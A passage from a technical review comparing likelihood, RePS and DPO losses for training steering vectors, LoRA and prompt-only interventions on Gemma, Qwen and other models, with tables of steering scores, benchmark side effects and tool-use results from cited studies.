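Wu and colleagues didn't test suppression with LoRA or LoReFT, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Testing LoRA would be especially informative because RePS trains it with the same negative factors that the test would use.

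### Related experiments on loss and family

The closest counterpart to the RePS experiments is by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*. They trained a vector, a LoRA and an ordinary weight update with the likelihood loss and with RePS, on Gemma-2-9B and on Qwen-2.5-7B. The tasks were ten AxBench concepts, the power-seeking questions and a personality test for psychopathy. All three interventions change the output of a linear layer. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $b$ its bias, the steered layer computes

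$$h' = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are steering factors. A vector trains only $\Delta b$, a LoRA trains a low-rank $\Delta W$, and the full update trains every entry of both. This sets the families up as different amounts of freedom in the same kind of change, which is a better way to isolate the number of parameters than comparing a vector with LoReFT.

Xu and colleagues measure the effect of each intervention with two quantities. If $L_p$ and $L_n$ are the negative log-probabilities of the responses with and without the concept, the preference log-odds are $L_n - L_p$. The utility log-odds are meant to capture whether the model can still do the task:

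$$\log \frac{e^{-L_p} + e^{-L_n}}{1 - e^{-L_p} - e^{-L_n}}$$

The curves have similar shapes for all three families. As the factor grows, the preference log-odds rise linearly and then level off. The utility log-odds peak when the factor is near zero and decline on both sides. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that they decline because large shifts push the hidden state out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. The similar shapes suggest that the three families share a trade-off between concept and quality, but they don't determine which loss gives the better trade-off, since curves of the same shape can have different heights.

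The utility measure is also a poor fit for long responses, because it treats two particular texts as the only valid answers. That makes sense for a multiple-choice question but not for an essay. In the invented pair from the first section, the backbone gives the chosen response a log-probability of −150 and the ordinary one −40, so the preference log-odds are −110 and the utility log-odds about −40. Adaptation A raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 20, which raises preference to −90 and leaves utility at about −40. Adaptation B lowers the log-probability of the ordinary response by 20, which also raises preference to −90 but lowers utility to about −60, even though the model may have moved that probability to an equally good definition in other words. The measure will therefore tend to penalise a loss that makes the ordinary response less likely, whatever the effect on the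 quality of the output.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares several trained methods on 50 concepts, using both familiar test prompts, which resemble those in training, and unfamiliar ones. It doesn't cross the losses with the families, but its results show how much a ranking depends on the prompts. A RePS vector improved the overall score by 0.879 on familiar prompts and LoRA by 0.690, but on unfamiliar prompts they improved it by 0.672 and 0.650. The vector brought in more of the concept in both cases but reduced instruction-following more, by 0.663 against LoRA's 0.187 on familiar prompts and by 0.889 against 0.510 on unfamiliar ones. The vector's lead of 0.19 in overall score almost disappears on unfamiliar prompts. The gains from RePS on AxBench are much smaller than that lead, and Wu and colleagues measured them only on the benchmark's standard instructions.

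In image and video models, which are a loose parallel, the family does seem to interact with the kind of training. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fits steering vectors and a LoRA of the same size to reproduce what reinforcement learning had taught a model. The two did not detectably differ on three models, but on a fourth, Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9 per cent of the improvement and the LoRA 69.7 per cent. With supervised fine-tuning, however, the LoRA did better. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of what separate LoRAs had learned about the faces of six fictional people, and a LoRA of the vectors' size recovered more.

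This looks like the interaction that the AxBench experiments fail to find between vectors and LoRA, but the task changed along with the training method. The supervised runs taught the model to draw a subject it couldn't draw before, whereas the reinforcement learning improved a model on things it could already attempt. If the capacity arguments are right, a vector will do badly when the behaviour is new, whichever loss is used. Gemma had already learned nearly all the AxBench concepts, which may be why vectors and LoRA gain equally from RePS there. Crossing the losses with the families on a task that the backbone can't yet do would test this, but none of the steering experiments does so.

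## Whether the token position of the intervention changes the better loss

A steering vector normally edits every token, while LoReFT edits only a few tokens of the prompt. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a preference loss helped steering vectors more than it helped LoReFT, but the two methods also differ in the form of their edits, so position may not explain the difference. Bao and colleagues added one vector at one layer and varied only whether it acted on the whole sequence or on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They trained both versions with each loss on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The preference loss steered better than the likelihood loss at both positions, by similar amounts, but it did clearly more damage to the models' other abilities only when the vector acted on the whole sequence.

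### Training the factor and the direction together

Every vector in this comparison has both its direction $v$ and its steering factor $\alpha$ trained. AxBench instead chooses the factor after training, and that choice is noisy. When Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS run on the 9B model, the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, depending on which five of the ten test instructions they used to choose the factor. That 0.075 range is larger than any gain they found from switching to the preference loss with jointly trained vectors.

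With joint training, the model computes the loss using the current shift $\alpha v$, and the optimiser Adam then adjusts $\alpha$ and $v$ separately. The shift changes by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

The last term explains why the two learning rates must be inversely proportional. Adam moves each parameter by roughly its learning rate at every update, whatever the size of the gradient, so this term has entries of about $\eta_\alpha \eta_v$, the product of the two learning rates. That product must stay constant as models get wider to keep the term moderate in size. The other two terms stay moderate if the initial values of $\alpha$ and $v$ are no larger than the order of their learning rates.

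Under both losses, the chosen whole-sequence vector for Gemma-2-2B started with a direction of length about 1 and a scaling factor of 96, so its initial shift was a random vector of length about 96. The prompt-only vector started with a shift of length about 540. These shifts disturb the model before training begins. This would be a problem for DPO because its margin would no longer start at zero, but the preference loss used here avoids that problem because it doesn't subtract a reference model's log-probabilities.

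### How an edit to four tokens reaches the response

Suppose the vector shifts a prompt token's hidden state at layer 10. From layer 11 onwards, the model computes that token's keys and values from the shifted state and caches them. The vector affects response tokens only through their attention to these cached keys and values, except that the last prompt token's final hidden state directly produces the first response token.

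Prefix tuning and a prompt-only vector both work through keys and values, but prefix tuning adds new positions that take attention away from the real text, while the vector changes existing positions.

On Gemma, the four edited tokens carry no content of their own. The first two mark the start of the text and the start of the user's turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. LoReFT's edit depends on the hidden state, but at these positions the hidden state hardly varies between prompts, so a prompt-only vector is very similar to a rank-1 LoReFT. The hidden state at the first two tokens can't vary at all, because they come before the instruction and attention doesn't reach later tokens. The last two can carry some information about the instruction. In the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026), the study's first author, Yuntai Bao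 (colored-dye), trained both methods on one concept at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. Their losses fell along almost identical curves, and their directions had cosine similarities above 0.96.

Bao and colleagues chose the four positions by a search on ten concepts, averaging over three seeds. Each cell below gives the highest steering score and the highest concept mark among the settings they tried, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

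| Edited tokens | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Qwen 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First two | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.78, 0.90 | 0.91, 1.00 |
| Last two | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.94 | 1.11, 1.28 |
| First two and last two | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.89, 1.09 | 1.13, 1.30 |

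Editing the whole prompt makes the concept appear most strongly in the response, but overall scores are poor because the model follows the instruction poorly. So a vector doesn't need to act on the response to make the concept appear there. The training data for this search contained no rejected responses, so the search used the likelihood loss. A preference loss might work best at other positions, but nobody has tested this.

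### The advantage is similar at both positions

The main experiment used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. Each cell gives the steering score under the likelihood loss, then under the preference loss, with the gain in brackets.

| Model | Whole sequence | First two and last two prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.736 → 0.769 (+0.033) | 0.758 → 0.803 (+0.045) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.821 → 0.886 (+0.065) | 0.859 → 0.905 (+0.046) |
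| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.919 → 0.982 (+0.063) | 1.049 → 1.102 (+0.053) |

The gain from changing the loss averages 0.054 for whole-sequence vectors and 0.048 for prompt-only vectors. The prompt-only gain is the larger of the two on the 2B model and the smaller on the other two models. On Qwen, moving the intervention adds 0.120 to 0.130, about twice as much as changing the loss.

All four Gemma gains exceed the noise if a difference between two methods on 500 concepts is uncertain by about ±0.025, as in the shift-adapter experiment in the previous section. On that assumption, a difference between two gains is uncertain by about ±0.035, and the observed differences on Gemma are only 0.012 and 0.019. Position is therefore unlikely to change which loss is better, but it could halve the advantage and the effect would be too small to detect in this experiment. The Qwen results are noisier, and every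 score comes from a single seed.

The amount of training also differed. On Gemma, Bao and colleagues used batches of 12 for the likelihood loss and 6 for the preference loss, and the preference vectors always had more updates. The prompt-only vectors on Qwen are a useful check because the preference loss had fewer updates than the likelihood loss (72 against 144), though at a higher learning rate for the direction (0.08 against 0.04), and it still gained 0.053.

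Bao and colleagues call their preference loss SimPO, but according to an appendix, it is the positive half of RePS. It has no margin $\gamma$ and, as printed, multiplies the average log-probability of the chosen response by the RePS weight $\beta^{+}$. Like RePS, it therefore comes close to a weighted likelihood loss when that response is very improbable. The comparison is thus little evidence about SimPO as Meng and colleagues defined it. It does help answer whether the negative half produced the whole advantage in the RePS experiments, which those experiments left open, because a smaller advantage remains here without the negative half or the sampling of factors.

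The results also make position a less likely reason for LoReFT's small gains. A prompt-only vector is nearly a rank-1 LoReFT, yet it gained 0.045 and 0.046 on the two Gemma models, while the rank-4 LoReFT of Wu and colleagues gained 0.019 on average. They also applied LoReFT at four layers and trained it with negative factors, and any of these differences could matter. In an appendix, Bao and colleagues mention that even rank-1 ReFT can overfit 72 examples on the 2B model, steering on the training instructions but not on new ones. Overfitting might hide a difference between losses, though they didn't test this.

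### Side effects do depend on position

The table compares the damage from whole-sequence vectors, described in the previous section, with the results for prompt-only vectors. Bao and colleagues measured both on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, shortened benchmarks with 100 questions each. The figures are percentages, first under the likelihood loss and then under the preference loss.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Whole sequence | Prompt only |
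|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyMMLU | Gemma-2-2B | 54.0 | 41.5 → 37.8 | 52.9 → 51.3 |
| tinyMMLU | Gemma-2-9B | 74.0 | 54.2 → 41.3 | 55.4 → 56.2 |
| tinyMMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 41.1 → 39.2 | 58.4 → 59.2 |
| tinyGSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 10.7 → 5.6 | 50.5 → 50.3 |
| tinyGSM8K | Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 8.6 → 4.2 | 68.4 → 66.8 |
| tinyGSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 6.6 → 6.9 | 78.2 → 79.2 |

With whole-sequence vectors, the preference loss lowers the 9B model's tinyMMLU score by 12.9 points more than the likelihood loss does. With prompt-only vectors, the two losses differ by at most 1.6 points on either test. The spread across concepts implies an uncertainty of about ±5 points for the first difference and about ±6.5 for the prompt-only difference on the same model, so the losses could differ by several points at the prompt-only position. On tinyMMLU, only the 9B results clearly show that the extra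 drop from the preference loss depends on position.

The whole-sequence results on tinyGSM8K are too close to zero to show much difference between the losses. Bao and colleagues also reduced the trained factors. At half strength, the likelihood vectors scored 33.6, 75.2 and 82.0 per cent on the three models, and the preference vectors scored 28.4, 59.1 and 77.6. The preference loss therefore does more damage to Qwen's arithmetic as well, although this is not visible at full strength.

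Some of the apparent damage comes from how answers are scored. When the concept is about programming, a steered model sometimes answers an arithmetic problem with a correct program instead of a number, and Bao and colleagues count this as wrong. Code concepts make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

In one example, a steered 2B model was asked how to make a cake. With the whole-sequence vector, three of the eight attention heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the instruction and attended instead to the marker that opens the text. The prompt-only vector left the attention pattern largely intact. This could explain the difference in damage between positions, but one concept and one instruction are weak evidence.

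### The extra damage comes mostly from stronger steering

With joint training, the steering strength can differ between losses, so one loss could do more damage simply by steering harder. Bao and colleagues also scored the tinyGSM8K answers from 0 to 2 for how much of the concept they contained. The likelihood loss ranks first on this measure too.

| Model | Whole sequence | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
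| Gemma-2-2B | 1.184 → 1.424 | 0.330 → 0.358 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.956 → 1.348 | 0.506 → 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.024 → 1.276 | 1.016 → 1.023 |

The preference loss raises the concept score by 0.24 to 0.39 over the likelihood loss for vectors applied to the whole sequence, and by at most 0.10 for vectors applied only to the prompt. It does more damage than the likelihood loss where it also adds much more of the concept.

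Bao and colleagues also measured the steering score when instructions tell the model to avoid the concept, with the whole-sequence factors at 100, 80 and 50 per cent of full strength. At 80 per cent, the likelihood vectors have the higher average accuracy on the two benchmarks, by about 5, 9 and 5 points on the three models, but the preference vectors withstand the attack better. Interpolating between the likelihood results at 80 and 100 per cent, to the point where both losses withstand the attack equally well, shrinks the likelihood loss's lead to about 4, 2 and 1 points. This rough calculation from a few averages suggests that most of the difference in damage is a difference in strength, which a user could undo by turning the factor down.

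The comparison between positions also depends on the amount of steering. The tinyGSM8K prompts are about 1,000 tokens long because they include five worked examples, and the four edited tokens have little influence on Gemma in prompts of that length. The prompt-only vectors preserve the 2B model's arithmetic partly because they hardly introduce the concept. On Qwen, position itself makes a large difference. Under the likelihood loss, both positions have concept scores of about 1.02, but accuracy is 6.6 per cent when the whole sequence is edited and 78.2 per cent when only the prompt is edited.

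For a prompt-only vector, these results favour the preference loss, because it steers a little better with no visible extra drop in accuracy. However, it needs rejected responses, and training a vector on the 2B model can take 8 minutes instead of about 1.5. For a whole-sequence vector, the choice depends on how much the model's other abilities matter.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports more favourable results for the preference loss with whole-sequence vectors. On Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, a RePS vector raised the concept mark by 0.919, compared with 0.706 for a likelihood vector. It also lowered the other two marks less. Instruction-following fell by 0.479 with RePS and 0.541 with likelihood, and fluency fell by 0.169 and 0.348. Each method was evaluated at the factor that gave its best overall score, which limits damage from excessive strength. But the likelihood vector was trained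 with the original AxBench recipe, without sampled factors, so the training recipe differs as well as the loss. These three marks also wouldn't show a loss of arithmetic or general knowledge.

### The effect of the layer is still unknown

Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, near the middle, so their experiment separates the effect of position from the effect of the loss only at that depth. They also tested only single vectors, and the result may not carry over to LoRA or to edits of higher rank.

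Two layer searches used only preference losses, so they don't show whether a likelihood loss would favour the same layers. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers used BiPO to search nine layers between 9 and 41 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and chose layer 31. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports results for SimPO at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B. Layer 12 had the lowest validation loss, and at layer 24 the accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses was no better than chance. Wu and colleagues trained vectors with both losses at two layers of each Gemma-2 model, but they used different concepts at each layer and tuned the settings only for the earlier one.

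Layer and position probably interact. A prompt-only vector depends on later layers to compute altered keys and values, and at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B only five or six layers remain. At the last layer, the vector could change only the first token of the response, whichever loss trained it. A whole-sequence vector at that layer would still affect every token. Training both kinds of vector with both losses at several depths, on the same list of concepts, would show whether the preference loss keeps its advantage when the prompt-only vector has less influence.

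## Likelihood training against DPO within LoRA

On AxBench, the preference loss RePS raised LoRA's steering score on Gemma-2 by 0.074 on average, using chosen responses that were strange by design. Most people who train a LoRA on preferences instead use DPO, with pairs in which the chosen response is simply the better answer. In the largest comparison on such pairs, DPO gave better open-ended answers than likelihood training when the LoRA started from an instruction-tuned model, but usually worse ones when it started from a raw pretrained model. When the answer is a single label, the two losses are almost the same and give almost the same results.

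### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The same preference pairs and open model allow three tests of likelihood training and DPO, and a loss can do well in one and badly in another. Training one LoRA with each loss from the same starting model tests DPO as a replacement for likelihood training. Training a LoRA on the chosen responses and then continuing with DPO tests DPO as an addition to likelihood training. Comparing the LoRA trained only on the chosen responses with the untouched model tests whether likelihood training helped at all.

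Many experiments don't separate the two losses. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained LoRAs on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the same pairs. With 230 human-labelled pairs for summarisation, the win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.41 to 0.20, and it took about 6,000 pairs to get back to the starting level. The trained models had been through both stages, so either loss could have caused the drop.

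Unequal training length is another common problem. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a study of the small model OPT-350M, likelihood training ran for two epochs but DPO with LoRA ran for only one because memory was limited.

### The better loss depends on the starting model

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar et al., 2024) reports over 300 experiments on using DPO instead of likelihood training. The experiments used two pretrained models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each, Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All four have about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The preference pairs came from two datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, each with a part about helpfulness and a part about harmlessness. In the harmlessness part of BeaverTails, for example, annotators had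 marked the chosen response safe and the rejected response unsafe.

The table gives the results for LoRA on BeaverTails, averaged over five seeds. Each figure is a percentage win rate against GPT-4 on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with the likelihood loss listed first and DPO second.

| Starting model | Trained on harmlessness pairs | Trained on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, pretrained | 4.6 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 3.0 |
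| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 6.7 → 5.9 | 8.9 → 6.0 |
| Vicuna, instruction-tuned | 11.2 → 13.3 | 12.4 → 20.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.3 → 13.7 | 12.3 → 19.0 |

DPO did worse than likelihood training in all four comparisons that started from a pretrained model and better in all four that started from an instruction-tuned one. Thakkar and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails runs with QLoRA, which stores the frozen backbone at lower precision to save memory, and the direction of the difference was unchanged in all eight cases.

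The results on HH-RLHF, which they used only with QLoRA, support half of this pattern. DPO again did better from both instruction-tuned models, by 2.5 to 7.3 points. But it also did better from the pretrained models on the helpfulness pairs, with win rates of 3.1 against 2.4 per cent for Mistral and 2.2 against 0.4 per cent for LLaMA-1. These win rates are so low that neither loss had produced a useful assistant. DPO thus did better in all twelve comparisons that started from instruction-tuned models, but whether the likelihood loss does better from pretrained models depends on the data.

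Toxicity scores show the same asymmetry. A separate reward model rated the responses to 1,000 provocative prompts, with higher scores for less toxic text. DPO scored higher in all twelve comparisons with instruction-tuned models and in seven of the twelve with pretrained ones. Pretrained Mistral's score fell from 1.3 before training to about −9.4 after DPO on the helpfulness pairs from BeaverTails, with both LoRA and QLoRA. The same model scored 3.2 after DPO on HH-RLHF.

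Thakkar and colleagues searched for the best LoRA rank and scaling separately for likelihood training and DPO, and the final settings differ in almost every respect.

| Setting | Likelihood | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Rank | 64 | 16 |
| Factor applied to the update | 0.25 | 2 |
| Matrices adapted | Query and value | All seven in each layer |
| Trainable parameters, LLaMA-1 | About 34 million | About 40 million |

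The last row is calculated from LLaMA's dimensions. The two LoRAs have similar numbers of parameters, but only the DPO version changes the feed-forward step, so the sizes of the differences between the losses are unreliable. However, the settings were the same for pretrained and instruction-tuned models, so they don't easily explain why the better loss changes with the starting model.

Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can't yet represent the reward that DPO needs. A simpler explanation, which they don't test, is that a raw pretrained model still has to learn to answer instructions. The likelihood loss trains it on every token of a good answer, while DPO can reach a low loss without making any good answer more likely, as with adaptation B in the first section. An instruction-tuned model already writes decent answers, so training it to prefer one answer over another is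 enough.

### Imitating chosen responses can make a good model worse

A chosen response is only better than the one it was paired with, and may still be worse than what the model would have written. Many of the "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF, for example, decline to answer, and a LoRA trained to imitate them learns to decline too.

Comparing the trained models with the untouched ones shows this. Before training, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 53.5 per cent on MMLU and 38.5 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The ranges cover training with QLoRA on the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs.

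| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 53.5 | 38.5 |
| Likelihood, BeaverTails | 51.8–51.9 | 36.6–37.1 |
| Likelihood, HH-RLHF | 50.2–50.7 | 35.4–35.6 |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 52.9–53.5 | 38.2–39.2 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF | 52.7–53.0 | 37.8–38.0 |

Likelihood training lowered both scores on both datasets, while DPO left them nearly unchanged. The drop was larger on HH-RLHF, whose responses are less informative. On pretrained Mistral, imitating the chosen BeaverTails responses raised the BIG-Bench Hard score from 39.5 to between 40.9 and 41.7. So part of DPO's lead on instruction-tuned models comes from the harm that imitation does, and a dataset of excellent responses might remove that part of the lead. Thakkar and colleagues did not test such a dataset in *A Deep Dive*, but they found that better data helped the likelihood loss more than it helped DPO.

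Concept steering is different, because its strange chosen responses have plenty to teach even an instruction-tuned model.

### With one-word answers the losses nearly coincide

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict the idea that pretrained models need likelihood training first. In both, the correct output is a single label.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 283,011 examples to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label the rejected one. Their main experiment tests each loss with both rank-8 LoRA and full fine-tuning. The figures are percentage accuracies on 40,430 development examples.

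| | Likelihood | Likelihood, then DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 87.70 | 88.48 | 0.78 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87 | 90.05 | 0.18 |
| Advantage of full fine-tuning | 2.17 | 1.57 | |

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters two to twelve times as much as the choice of loss, depending on which gaps one compares. DPO also appears to help LoRA more than it helps full fine-tuning. With this many examples, the sampling error of a difference between two accuracies is at most about ±0.4 points, so the gain for LoRA is larger than the chance selection of questions would produce, but the gain for full fine-tuning is not. This leaves out variation between training runs, which may be larger, and Feng and Yang ran each setting only once.

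The DPO models also trained for longer. The fully fine-tuned one had nine epochs of likelihood training and then five of DPO, and no model was trained for those five extra epochs with the likelihood loss instead. This probably matters little for full fine-tuning, since accuracy had already peaked at the ninth of ten epochs. Feng and Yang describe the LoRA as converged too, but a fresh optimiser and a new learning rate could still have improved it under either loss.

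A more basic difficulty is that DPO, as the paper prints it, has no reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

The classifier turns the final hidden state into one score per label. Write $z$ for the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. With two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly $z$. The two losses are then

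$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{printed DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

The two losses would be identical at $\beta = 1$, but Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which leaves more weight on examples the model already gets right. At $z = 5$, an example has 1.3 per cent of the weight it had at $z = 0$ under the likelihood loss, and 54 per cent under the printed DPO loss. If the code matches the formula, the experiment compares two versions of the likelihood loss. The code may well include a reference model, in which case the losses differ more, but both still depend on $z$ alone.

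This would explain why DPO worked without any likelihood training beforehand. DPO reached 89.46 per cent with full fine-tuning from pretrained GPT-2, compared with 89.87 per cent for the likelihood loss. Feng and Yang give a similar reason, that the preference signal here closely resembles the supervised one.

They also tried a task with long answers, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. DPO raised the overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. This gain means little, because scores from repeated sampling of a single likelihood-trained model also had a standard deviation of 0.28. The test was also very small, with 65 to 325 pairs.

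Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained LoRAs on the pretrained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models. Each example describes a dilemma between two values, such as honesty and autonomy, and the model has to answer "A" or "B". In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework, and can tell the parents or keep the secret. The training data contain no explicit rule, but the correct answer always favours the same value, so the model has to infer the priority from 3,200 examples.

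Before training, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. Training with either loss removed this bias and brought scores to about 98 per cent or more on machine-written test dilemmas. On 60 dilemmas written by people, likelihood training stayed above 90 per cent and DPO did slightly worse. The comparison is fairer than most because both losses used the same rank, attention matrices and batch size, and both ran for five epochs. However, each pair of values has only 20 human-written dilemmas, so a single answer changes the score by five percentage points and could account for a small drop.

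With one-letter answers, the likelihood loss raises the probability of the right letter relative to every other token, while DPO raises it relative to the other letter. The prompt already asks for a letter, so this difference hardly matters. Neither study therefore refutes the pattern in *A Deep Dive*, which concerns open-ended answers. Both studies show that starting from a pretrained model does not in itself hinder DPO.

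### Adding DPO after likelihood training

To tell whether a second stage with DPO is worth it, one needs a control that continues likelihood training for the same number of steps. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) include such a control in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B to use a simulated office assistant's tools for finding contacts, moving meetings and sending email. They then continued training the same LoRA for 300 steps in several ways.

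In the DPO version, half of the batches contained pairs. Each pair had the same conversation up to some point, followed by a good action and a bad one, such as asking before deleting an event and deleting it without asking. Programs created the bad actions from rules or from wasteful solutions, so they weren't the model's own mistakes. The other half of the batches used ordinary likelihood training, as did all of the control's batches.

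| Test | First stage only | More likelihood training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks, success | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| New kinds of office task, success | 81.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Online shop with unseen tools, success | 82.6% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Payments, cancellations and refunds without asking, 547 shop tasks | 24 | 24 | 5 |
| Declining when no tool fits | 75.0% | 77.5% | 69.2% |

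The extra likelihood training changed almost nothing, so the first stage had already learned what it could from the good examples. DPO made the model more careful in the shop, but also made it complete about 90 fewer of the 547 tasks. Both drops in success rate, 2.6 and 16.6 points, are larger than the sampling error, though each version was trained only once.

The last row drops because about 13 per cent of the pairs contrast a tool call with a refusal, and all of these favour the call. The DPO model therefore called a tool more often when it shouldn't have. Preference training relies on contrasts, so pairs that all favour one behaviour can make the model overuse it. Kovalenko and Redchych got better results with likelihood training alone by adding 1,500 examples in which the right answer was to decline. This raised the last row to 89.6 per cent, although the model then made 64 payments,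 cancellations and refunds without asking.

In another recent case, DPO made no difference. *Augur* (2026), which predicts how people react to changes in products and policies, used a LoRA on Qwen3-32B. The model got 31 of 50 test cases right after likelihood training and the same 31 right after DPO.

DPO did much better in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026). It added 176 Elo points to a likelihood-trained version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, equivalent to winning 73 per cent of direct comparisons against that version. The learning rates, a few millionths, are typical of full fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to LoRA. Unlike the tool-use study, this one measured chat quality, and its preference data were separate from the first-stage data, so the model could learn something new from DPO. The study had no control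 with more likelihood training.

These experiments suggest that a DPO stage helps when the preference pairs contain information the first stage lacked and the goal is better open-ended answers. There's little reason to expect a gain on a task with checkable answers and plenty of good examples.

Likelihood training also affects how much DPO can add. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), lowering the learning rate for likelihood training of a pretrained Llama-3 model from 0.00002 to 0.000005 moderately improved the results of that stage. The improvement was much larger after DPO, whose settings were unchanged. Tuning likelihood training for its own score may therefore give DPO a poor starting point.

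Some recipes use both losses at once. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains a LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO plus a likelihood term on the chosen response. The likelihood term is a sensible protection against likelihood displacement, but we can't tell from a model trained on the sum of the two losses which is better.

### Keeping the right reference between the stages

As the first section explained, switching the LoRA off gives the wrong reference for DPO after likelihood training. Kovalenko and Redchych used the original backbone as the reference in their first round of experiments. Likelihood training had already lowered the log-probability of bad actions by about 7 per token relative to the backbone. For a bad action of ten tokens, that alone adds 70 × 0.1 = 7 to the DPO margin at $\beta = 0.1$. The gradient weight therefore starts at 0.0009 instead of 0.5, which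 leaves DPO almost no training signal.

In practice their runs didn't stall, because a second error averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, which shrank the margin, so the loss kept updating the weights. A third error suppressed the tokens that end a tool call, leaving up to 68 per cent of calls unclosed even though the training curves looked perfect. In the corrected runs, they kept the first-stage LoRA in memory as a frozen second adapter and used it as the reference. Anyone who reads that DPO failed after likelihood training with LoRA should check which reference was used.

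### Each combination needs its own learning rate

A fair comparison of losses needs a well-tuned learning rate for each setup, because the best rate depends on the loss, the method family and the rank. For likelihood training, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 for every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at least ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best rate falls as the rank rises if the factor multiplying the LoRA update stays constant.

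Small errors in the learning rate can affect the score more than the choice of loss does. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), halving the learning rate of a LoRA that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe raised its score by 1.67 points, and doubling the rate lowered it by 5.82. Both changes are larger than the 0.78 points that DPO added to LoRA on GPT-2. The learning rates in the GPT-2 experiments were also not equally well chosen, because Feng and Yang picked their DPO rate of 0.000005 on fully fine-tuned models and then used it throughout. If DPO needs a higher rate with LoRA, as likelihood training does, it could improve LoRA by more than they measured.

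Researchers choose the learning rate for DPO with LoRA more by custom than by measurement. Thakkar and colleagues set it at a quarter of the rate they used for likelihood training. *Ada-RS* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to decide when to reason at length, uses a tenth, without extensive tuning. Kovalenko and Redchych used the same rate for both losses, so their DPO result might improve with a learning-rate search.

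DPO is very sensitive to its settings. In the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on the 4-billion-parameter model were 295 Elo points apart, more than the 176 points that DPO added. The worst combination left the model below its starting point. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that was best on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on another. The loss on held-out pairs predicted benchmark results poorly, with rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18.

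No published experiment appears to compare likelihood training and DPO under both LoRA and full fine-tuning on a current open model, with a separate hyperparameter search for each of the four combinations. The searches needn't take a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30 per cent of the way through a DPO run had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so most of the poor settings could be dropped early.

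## Likelihood training against DPO within soft prompts and prefixes

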